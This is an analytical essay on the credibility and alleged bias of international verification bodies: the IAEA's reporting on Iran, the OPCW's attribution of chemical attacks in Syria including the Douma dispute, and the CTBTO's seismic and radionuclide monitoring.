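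Israel could not influence what the inspectors found as easily as it influenced where they looked. Unlike the laptop documents, the swab results can be accepted without trusting the people who supplied the tip. Iran has suggested that saboteurs planted the particles. This is conceivable, since Israeli agents had removed half a tonne of documents from Tehran, but Iran has not produced evidence that convinced the agency.

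### The Amano cable

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei after narrowly winning the post in 2009 with American support. In a cable to Washington that October, the American mission in Vienna reported that Amano had told it he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme. WikiLeaks obtained the cable, and *The Guardian* published it in late 2010.

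A year after the leak, Amano published the agency's most detailed account of that alleged programme. More than ten member states had supplied some of the information, which he judged credible overall. He concluded that Iran had run a structured effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003. Iran dismissed the evidence as fabricated, and Robert Kelley, an American former inspector, thought much of it was old and thin.

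The cable is an American diplomat's account of what Amano said, and diplomats like to report that an important official is on their side. Amano may also have told the United States, his main backer, what it wanted to hear. Even on a generous reading, though, the Director General promised one member state his support on a case he had not yet judged.

Amano's later conduct fits the cable less well. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. That December Amano reported that Iran's earlier weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and wanted others to isolate Iran, but Amano kept reporting that Iran was observing the limits. He would have been unlikely to do this if he were taking direction from Washington.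 Yet a promise in a private meeting is much easier to remember than years of quarterly reports, and Iran's officials could quote the cable whenever the agency criticised them.

### The report of May 2025

Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, took over in December 2019 after Amano's death. By then Iran had begun to exceed the limits in the 2015 agreement. It later started enriching uranium to 60% purity, close to the roughly 90% considered weapons grade, and removed many of the agency's cameras.

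On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board a long report it had requested the previous November. He concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. He also wrote that the agency had no credible indications that such a programme was still under way. The report was confidential, but journalists soon obtained it.

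The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. In its resolution, it described the secretariat's efforts as "professional, independent and impartial" and accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations for the uranium (IAEA, 2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, striking nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three enrichment and conversion sites on 22 June.

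In a CNN interview on 17 June, Grossi said the agency did not have "any proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". Baqaei replied that this came too late. He said Grossi had obscured the truth in a biased report, which Western governments then used to write their resolution.

Grossi had not changed his mind. He had written much the same thing in May, but that report was also full of alarming findings, and most people heard about those first. A secretariat that knows governments are considering war has a particular duty to display its most reassuring finding prominently. But finding no proof of a weapons effort does not verify that there is none, and Grossi had told governments for years that he couldn't verify that.

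### Suspension, votes and referral

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. It formally ended the agreement after the Board demanded full access on 20 November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

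The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the Board adopted another resolution, which called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) notes that the referral rested on the old uranium traces, although Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites had by then become a separate dispute.

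The Board had put off the referral for 15 months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five meetings at which the Board could have reported Iran but gave it more time. The four governments present this as patience but also call the referral a "mandatory obligation", and the two claims are hard to reconcile. If the Board can postpone a legal duty five times for diplomatic reasons, Iran can reasonably say that the Board timed the referral for diplomatic reasons too.

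Selected Board votes on Iran show how much the politics changed over two decades:

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| November 2009 | 25 | 3 | 6 | For |
| November 2011 | 32 | 2 | 1 | For |
| September 2012 | 31 | 1 | 3 | For |
| June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 | Against |
| June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Against |
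| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Against |
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Against |
| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Russia and China supported the 2011 resolution, which followed a report based partly on foreign intelligence. They opposed the non-compliance finding of June 2025, although it rested largely on uranium traces found by the agency's own inspectors. The quality of the evidence therefore does not explain why they changed sides. Between the two votes, the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran, which Russia and China had also signed. Both countries later drew closer to Iran, which supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine and sold most of its oil to China. Russian diplomats have mainly argued that the traces are decades old and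 pose no present danger, and that resolutions make Iran less willing to cooperate. Russia and China also joined Iran in rejecting the return of UN sanctions as legally void.

Their prediction about cooperation has been fairly accurate, since Iran reduced access after several of these votes. Those reductions are an argument against passing resolutions, but they don't show that the inspectors were wrong.

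Abstentions may be a better guide to opinion among states with less at stake. They fell from 12 in November 2025 to eight in the referral vote. But some of the Board's members are replaced every year, so the drop could reflect the new membership rather than governments changing their positions.

### Who is to blame for the missing uranium?

Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not verified this stock since. They also do not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. Between September and November 2026, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume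 at bombed* (Murphy, 2026).

Najafi argues that military attacks have made access to the sites "materially impossible". In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, he adds that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. The Western governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections. But in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they reply that there is no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out, that the agency is ready to return at short notice, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi repeated the demand for access at a Security Council meeting in October.

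The Western governments have the better legal argument, but they are less persuasive about what a warned state should infer from Iran's refusal of access. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that Iran is secretly moving towards a bomb, and believes Iran would refuse access 90% of the time if it were. In peacetime, an Iran with nothing to hide might refuse only 10% of the time, so a refusal would raise the government's estimate to about 69%. If bombing makes even an innocent Iran refuse 70% of the time, the same refusal raises the estimate only to about 24%. The attacks therefore made inspections harder to carry out and Iran's refusal harder to interpret. They do not explain Iran's failure to account for the uranium traces, because it had more than five years to do that before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

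### Selective condemnation and Grossi's candidacy

In November 2026 Grossi "strongly condemned" the killing of a staff member at Ukraine's Russian-controlled Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Iran's mission in Vienna praised the phrase and asked why he had not used it when the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites or when assassins killed Iranian scientists. Voice of Vienna's *Iran Accuses Nuclear Watchdog Chief of Picking Sides on Condemnations* (2026) reports the mission's claim that such selectivity served only for "building one's resume".

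The mission also claimed that Grossi had stayed silent about the bombing, which was untrue. Nine days later, Baqaei acknowledged that Grossi had said nuclear facilities must not come under attack, and complained instead that Grossi had not condemned those responsible. Iran has a fair case on this narrower point. The two governments had announced their strikes, so Grossi could have attributed them without an investigation. He could argue that a plant worker's death is different from damage to a building, but the strikes on Iran killed people too. Like WHO's praise of China, his wording gave a suspicious government a reason to doubt him on matters where his evidence was much stronger.

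Iran's broader charge of a double standard concerns Israel, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. Grossi replied that he would be guilty of a double standard if Israel belonged to the treaty and he treated it differently from Iran, as quoted in Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026). Baqaei objected that this confuses legal status with impartiality, and that Israel's absence from the treaty should not permanently shield it from demands that it join. Grossi is right about what his inspectors can do, because they cannot enforce an agreement that Israel never signed. The inequality Baqaei describes is real, but governments created it when they made the treaty voluntary, and even a perfectly impartial secretariat would have to work within it.

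The remark about a resume referred to Grossi's campaign to become UN Secretary-General. Argentina nominated him in November 2025, and he has remained head of the IAEA while running. A candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Three countries, apparently all permanent members, opposed Grossi in the informal secret ballot of 20 November, according to Reuters' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Goldberg's *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing* (2026) counted him among four serious contenders before the next poll, on 30 November, but described a race emerging between two other candidates after it.

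Grossi therefore wants a promotion that the United States, Russia or China could each deny him, and he reports on a dispute that divides them. This gives him an obvious reason not to condemn American bombing. It gives him much less reason to exaggerate the evidence against Iran, since that would annoy Russia and China. The May 2025 report also came six months before his nomination, though people had discussed his ambitions earlier. Nobody has shown that the candidacy altered a finding. But a government that dislikes a report can now attribute it to his ambition, and he cannot disprove this while he is a candidate.

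### When an accurate report is dangerous

Iran's claim that the agency's evidence is false is the weakest of its three complaints. Inspectors themselves found the uranium particles, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency. The old intelligence documents are more open to doubt. American intelligence agencies also concluded in 2007 that Iran had had a weapons programme, which it stopped in 2003. This gives the IAEA's account only limited support, because the United States had supplied some of the agency's evidence.

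The complaint about the use of force is harder to dismiss. The June 2025 resolution probably did not cause the war, but its finding of non-compliance, a day before the attack, made it easier for Iran's enemies to present the war as a response to Iranian wrongdoing. Netanyahu said that in November 2024, long before Grossi's report, he had ordered preparations for an attack. The American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and President Trump said in June that he did not care what she had said. Since he disregarded his own intelligence service, he is unlikely to have waited for the IAEA's vote.

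Iran also has a more practical worry, which is that its enemies could use what inspectors find. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran asked the IAEA to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" information about its programme. The United States had just offered up to $20 million for such information. Grossi's reports go to the agency's member states, which include the United States and Israel. Inspectors who did their job properly and confirmed that most of the enriched uranium had survived in a particular tunnel might show two hostile air forces where to strike.

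This danger increases with the accuracy of what inspectors report, so making them more impartial would not remove it. Stricter confidentiality could reduce it. For example, the agency could confirm the quantity of uranium to the Board without giving its location, but governments would then have to trust the secretariat more. In its November report, the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Iran insisted that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, and no Director General can prevent such threats.

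## Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria

At the IAEA, governments decide whether a country has broken the rules. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have a larger role. In June 2018, member states told them to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, objected that this turned a technical body into a prosecutor.

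The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. OPCW inspectors watch countries destroy their chemical weapons, visit chemical plants and investigate reports of attacks. All the members meet in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on the Executive Council, which acts as the governing board.

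### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In 2000 the members unanimously re-elected him for a term due to end in May 2005. But in February 2002 the United States, one of the largest funders, asked him to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. American officials denied this.

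The International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) records that in March 2002 the United States put a no-confidence motion against Bustani to the Executive Council. The motion fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

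Bustani argued before the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not rule on that claim, but it wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to dismiss him at the insistent request of the United States. It set the dismissal aside because the members had given him only vague reasons and no fair hearing. It reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if governments could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked. The OPCW had to pay Bustani his lost salary and 50,000 euros in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already held it for almost a year. The ruling therefore made it more expensive to dismiss a Director-General unlawfully, but a government could still force one out.

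### From "what" to "who"

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the weapons it declared. Reports of gas attacks continued, so in 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a Fact-Finding Mission. It could establish whether chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them.

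In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and Islamic State for two others. Russia voted to renew the team's mandate in 2016, after the team had first blamed Syria. In October 2017 Russia vetoed another renewal, saying it wanted to see the team's next report first. That report held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed renewal again in November.

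Britain then proposed giving the job to the OPCW's own staff. According to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, the Conference agreed on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria. The vote met the two-thirds requirement, which ignores abstentions, but fewer than half of the OPCW's members voted for the change.

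The secretariat's new power also differed by country. The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires it to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, it may help identify perpetrators only if the country where the attack happened asks. Syria's record was a good reason to start there, but a secretariat can't apply the same standard to every state if its members give it a different mandate for one of them.

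### Russia's objections

The day before the vote, Georgy Kalamanov, the head of Russia's delegation, argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) that the Convention did not give the OPCW the power to assign blame, so members would have to amend the treaty first. He also insisted that only the Security Council and international courts could identify a guilty state.

The Convention lets the Conference decide any matter within the treaty's scope, but it has no explicit provision for naming culprits. India and South Africa had no Syrian ally to protect, while Russia's motives are easier to doubt because it had just used its Security Council veto to end the previous investigation.

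Kalamanov's complaints about evidence deserve more attention. The Fact-Finding Mission had concluded that chemical attacks took place in Ltamenah and Saraqib without ever visiting either town. He said all its samples from both towns came from the White Helmets, rescue workers who operated in rebel-held areas with funding from Western governments. Inspectors normally record everyone who handles a sample between the ground and the laboratory, because any of them could tamper with it. He also asked for more geographically balanced teams.

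The inspectors had stayed away because of the danger, and attackers had ambushed one of their convoys in 2014. They also did not always depend on Assad's enemies for evidence. At Khan Shaykhun, samples that the Syrian government supplied tested positive for sarin. But Kalamanov was right that a suspicious state has less reason to accept evidence that one side has handled.

### Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus, witnesses reported a gas attack that killed 43 people. Two yellow gas cylinders had landed in residential buildings. A week later, before inspectors had reached the town, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government sites in response. When the inspectors arrived, the rebels had already surrendered Douma, and government and Russian forces controlled it.

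The Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. It did not say who was responsible. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* notes that the inspectors saw signs of tampering at the site and recorded details that independent analysts considered consistent with a drop from an aircraft, which the rebels did not have.

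Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with the report. In May 2019 an academic group critical of Western policy on Syria published a leaked engineering assessment by one of them, Ian Henderson. He thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from the air. Later leaks included objections by Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on an early draft.

The dissenters cited photographs and videos of bodies lying close together with heavy foam at their mouths, and toxicologists consulted by the team in June 2018 who doubted that chlorine would kill people so quickly. They also argued that some of the chlorine compounds in the samples appeared only in tiny amounts and could have had ordinary sources. Henderson thought that the damage to the cylinders and roofs did not fit a fall from a helicopter. He and Whelan complained that managers had removed these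 doubts from the report and excluded most of the staff who had been to Douma. In January 2020 Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members that by July 2018 the team had had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred". He also said that he did not consider himself a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard (UN 2020). *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation*, from the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, maintains that the final report never resolved the scientific problems.

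The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that the team did most of its analysis after Whelan left in August 2018. It examined more samples, interviewed more witnesses and consulted engineers in three countries, who concluded that the damage was consistent with falling cylinders. SABC News reported that Arias described Henderson as a liaison officer who had only temporarily helped to collect information in Douma.

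This is a reasonable answer to the charge that managers ignored the evidence, since early doubts may not survive further work. Arias was less convincing about why the report left out Henderson's assessment. He said it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate, and that Henderson had been told to give it to the new team that would assign blame. But the published report also discussed how the cylinders had hit the roofs. It is hard to see why such analysis counted as attribution if it suggested a hoax but as fact-finding if it suggested an aircraft. The OPCW could have published Henderson's calculations next to those of the outside engineers and explained where they differed.

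### The inquiry into the leaks

The OPCW had outside investigators look into the leaks, and they interviewed 29 witnesses between July 2019 and February 2020, according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. Henderson and Whelan declined to take part. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that both men had broken the rules on confidential information.

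Arias called the two men "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald. An inquiry into who had leaked documents could not show that their views lacked evidence. The OPCW learned from it how the two men had behaved, but a government that suspected a cover-up wanted an answer about the cylinders.

Bustani sided with the dissenters. In October 2020 Russia invited him to brief the Security Council about Douma, and Western members voted to stop him from speaking. He had no first-hand knowledge of the investigation, but blocking a former Director-General made the OPCW's defenders look as if they had something to hide.

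### The finding of 2023

The new Investigation and Identification Team published its conclusions on Douma in January 2023, after two years' work. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase and dropped the two cylinders. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*, the team identified four alleged perpetrators but did not publish their names. Daily Sabah reports that the team also tested and rejected Syria's claim that rebels had staged the scene with the bodies of people killed elsewhere.

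This answers much of the dissenters' case, because the team directly examined the theory that the attack was a hoax. Staging it would have meant bringing in dozens of bodies, planting two heavy cylinders in a town under bombardment, and trusting many witnesses to keep the secret. The helicopter is the much better explanation. Still, "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and Syria had refused to let the team into the country. The team also reported to Arias, who had already publicly dismissed the dissenters, so a state that distrusted him had little reason to see the team as independent of him.

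### Did naming culprits cost the OPCW Russia's trust?

Russia was rejecting the OPCW's findings before the organisation could name culprits. In his statement before the vote, Kalamanov dismissed the reports on Ltamenah and Saraqib, which identified no culprit. He also disputed the OPCW's confirmation that a nerve agent had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, an attack Britain blamed on Russia. McLeish recounts that in April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi. After the vote, Russia and Syria rejected the 2019 report on Douma, which also named no culprit.

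Naming culprits may have done its damage before the OPCW's own staff took over the task, since Russia supported the joint UN-OPCW team at first and turned against it in 2017. In Syria it was also hard to separate what had happened from who had done it. Only one side had aircraft, so a report that a gas cylinder probably fell from the sky implicated that side, whatever the inspectors' mandate. Keeping attribution out of the OPCW would therefore have protected it only if its inspectors had also left out inconvenient physical evidence.

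Attribution more clearly harmed the OPCW's ability to take decisions. In October 2018 the Executive Council failed by one vote to adopt a budget that included money for the new work. The Conference then passed it by 99 votes to 27, after Russia and Iran had forced votes on amendments. But opposition did not grow after the staff began to name Syria. In April 2021, after two attribution reports, members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The 2018 vote with 24 opponents was on a different question, so the fall to 15 is only weak evidence that the reports had persuaded anyone. It does count against the prediction that attribution would split the organisation.

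### Russia loses its seat

In November 2023 Russia failed to win a place on the Executive Council for the first time. It received 65 votes and needed 66, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) reports that Russia got 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, its fourth defeat in a row. In *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, Lithuania's foreign ministry attributes the first defeat to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its violations of the Convention. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how members judged the dispute over Syria.

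The defeats make it harder to win back Russia's confidence. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complains in Telyashev's *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026) that states with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats. If he is right about the number, that group could block any decision that needs two-thirds of the Council, though it could not pass one alone.

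In about three years, Russia has sent the OPCW some 40 notes accusing Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and it hopes that OPCW experts will visit Russia in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). Russia has reason to keep appealing to a body thought to lean against it, since a finding in Russia's favour would be more convincing from such a body.

### What inspectors found after Assad

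Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the new government had helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany), written for a Syrian human rights group, puts the number at more than 70. The inspectors also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, an additive that investigators had already linked to government attacks.

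The OPCW had reported for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and these discoveries prove it right. They also support its findings on particular attacks. Hammoud (2026) reports in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, an article for Syria's state news agency, that some of the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. A hidden stock of matching weapons is what one would expect if Assad's forces carried out those attacks, and it is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that his opponents staged them.

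None of the published finds settles the dispute over Douma. The hidden sarin programme shows that Assad's government lied to the OPCW about chemical weapons, which makes its denials about Douma less credible. But it doesn't show who dropped two chlorine cylinders, because chlorine has many ordinary uses. Flight logs or orders from Dumayr airbase would be much stronger evidence, if they survive among the documents.

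The new government has its own interest in the answer. Its leaders fought Assad, whose side accused rebels of staging attacks, and it chooses which documents to hand over. All seven countries in the task force helping it destroy the remaining weapons voted for the attribution mandate in 2018. But the inspectors examined the munitions themselves and have verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

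Syria now praises the OPCW, which Assad's government called politicised. Its UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, described the discoveries as a "major leap forward in delivering accountability". Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that Syria would ever make a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes had hit some of the sites. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026. Russia had no seat on the Council, so it could not have voted against the decision.

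## Nuclear-test monitoring: shared data without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, records explosions and earthquakes worldwide and sends every member the same measurements, but it leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The OPCW's staff, by contrast, can name who carried out a chemical attack in Syria. The CTBTO has attracted few accusations of bias, but in February 2026 the United States and China used its work to support opposite conclusions about the same day in 2020.

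### From a tremor to a bulletin

The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has 178 ratifications but can't take effect until nine more states from a list of 44 ratify it. Of these nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Rombach 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*). Until the treaty takes effect, the CTBTO is formally a preparatory body.

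The monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, of which 307 are certified. Seismic stations measure ground vibrations, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter radioactive particles from the air, and some also detect radioactive gases such as xenon. Only radioactivity can prove that an underground explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way. Radioactive gas from the explosion may take weeks to reach a detector, or may never escape from the rock.

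The host country usually runs the stations on its own territory. Stations add a digital signature to their data so the CTBTO can tell if someone has altered it on the way to Vienna. There, computers pick out signals that rise above the background noise and look for a single time and place that would explain signals at several stations. They produce three automatic lists of events, the first within about two hours. Analysts then check the last list, discard mistakes and search for events the computers missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), about 60% of the bulletin's events first appear on the automatic list. The CTBTO also marks events that look natural, for example because they happened deeper than anyone can drill.

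Members can obtain the raw recordings as well as the lists and bulletins, and the treaty's protocol leaves them the final judgement about the nature of any event. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can therefore have its own seismologists examine the same recordings, including those from a rival's territory. Russia hosts 32 of the monitoring facilities, according to the CTBTO.

### North Korea's six tests

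The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests:

| Date | Time (UTC) | Magnitude measured by the CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 01:35 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 00:54 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 02:57 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 01:30 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 00:30 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 03:30 | 6.1 |

In 2013 members received the first automatic estimate of the time, place and magnitude of North Korea's nuclear test little more than an hour after the explosion, before North Korea had announced it. The Security Council responded to each of North Korea's six tests with sanctions, and Russia, China and the United States voted for them every time.

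This agreement is weaker evidence for the CTBTO's approach than it looks. North Korea announced every test, so nobody had to trust the CTBTO over a government's denial. The network found clear traces of xenon only after the tests of 2006 and 2013. For the other four, it showed that a large explosion had occurred at the test site, and North Korea confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

Governments interpreted the measurements differently. South Korea first put the yield of North Korea's 2017 test at about 50 kilotons, while Japan settled on 160. Converting a seismic magnitude into a yield requires assumptions about the depth of the explosion and the surrounding rock. The gap had no political consequences, since even the lower figure was far above the yield of any earlier North Korean test.

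The agreement about what to do has since broken down. Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, complained in February 2026 that Russia, now allied with North Korea, calls that country's nuclear programme a "closed issue" (DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). Russia changed its policy without disputing any of the measurements.

In 2012 the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that radioactive traces found around the Korean peninsula in 2010 came from small, secret nuclear explosions. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched recordings from a seismic station in northeastern China covering the five days that De Geer's scenarios required. They concluded that no explosion close to the proposed size could have taken place. Richards warned in Columbia University's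 State of the Planet (2012) that a false alarm could start a war.

The argument continued in 2015, when two other seismologists reported a tiny event on 12 May 2010 that they thought was a nuclear test. A later study by a team including Kim and Richards found it more like an earthquake. Open data let scientists check one another's work, but the checking took years, and a government facing an emergency would have had to decide much sooner.

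### The silent stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Many foreign experts believed the weapon was a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The Moscow Times reported that four of the CTBTO's stations recorded an event at the time of the explosion.

TASS reported that two Russian radionuclide stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. Others stopped a few days later. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation in which the radioactive plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August (Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019)). The operators reported communication and network problems. Meduza (2019) pointed out that Russia's Defence Ministry ran the stations and had also carried out the failed test.

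Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) examined whether both stations could have gone silent together by coincidence. If each were out of action on 5% of days for unrelated reasons, both would be silent on only one day in 400, on average. But a fault in a shared network could stop both at once, which is roughly what Russia said had happened. The timing makes deliberate withholding much more likely but doesn't prove it.

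Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending station data was "entirely voluntary" and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, according to The Fiji Times. He had a reasonable legal case, because the treaty was not in force and nobody had tested a nuclear explosive. But it was a bad precedent for a monitoring system, because a state that can switch off its stations after an accident can also do so after a test.

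By 20 August two of the stations were back and sending the data they had stored. Zerbo praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation". His praise resembled Tedros's praise of China but was less misleading, because the CTBTO had already disclosed that the stations were silent. WHO may never learn of a disease report that a government holds back, but here the missing data was visible and drew attention to the accident. Stations in other countries also limited what Russia could hide. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis told Reuters that the network was too dense for one country to conceal an event by withholding data.

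### Did China test in June 2020?

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, responded the same day that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). This overstated the network's ability, and the CTBTO had to qualify the claim three months later.

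On 6 February 2026 DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations. Floyd (2026) replied the same day, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, that the CTBTO's monitoring network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" and that later analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

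China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, quoted the first part of this reply and left out the limit. He argues in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026) that Floyd's finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless. The finding does not demonstrate this, because the United States was alleging a test that the network would probably have missed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that China tested that day. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 1% if the network would catch such a test 95% of the time, but only to about 19% if the test was well hidden and the network would catch it 5% of the time.

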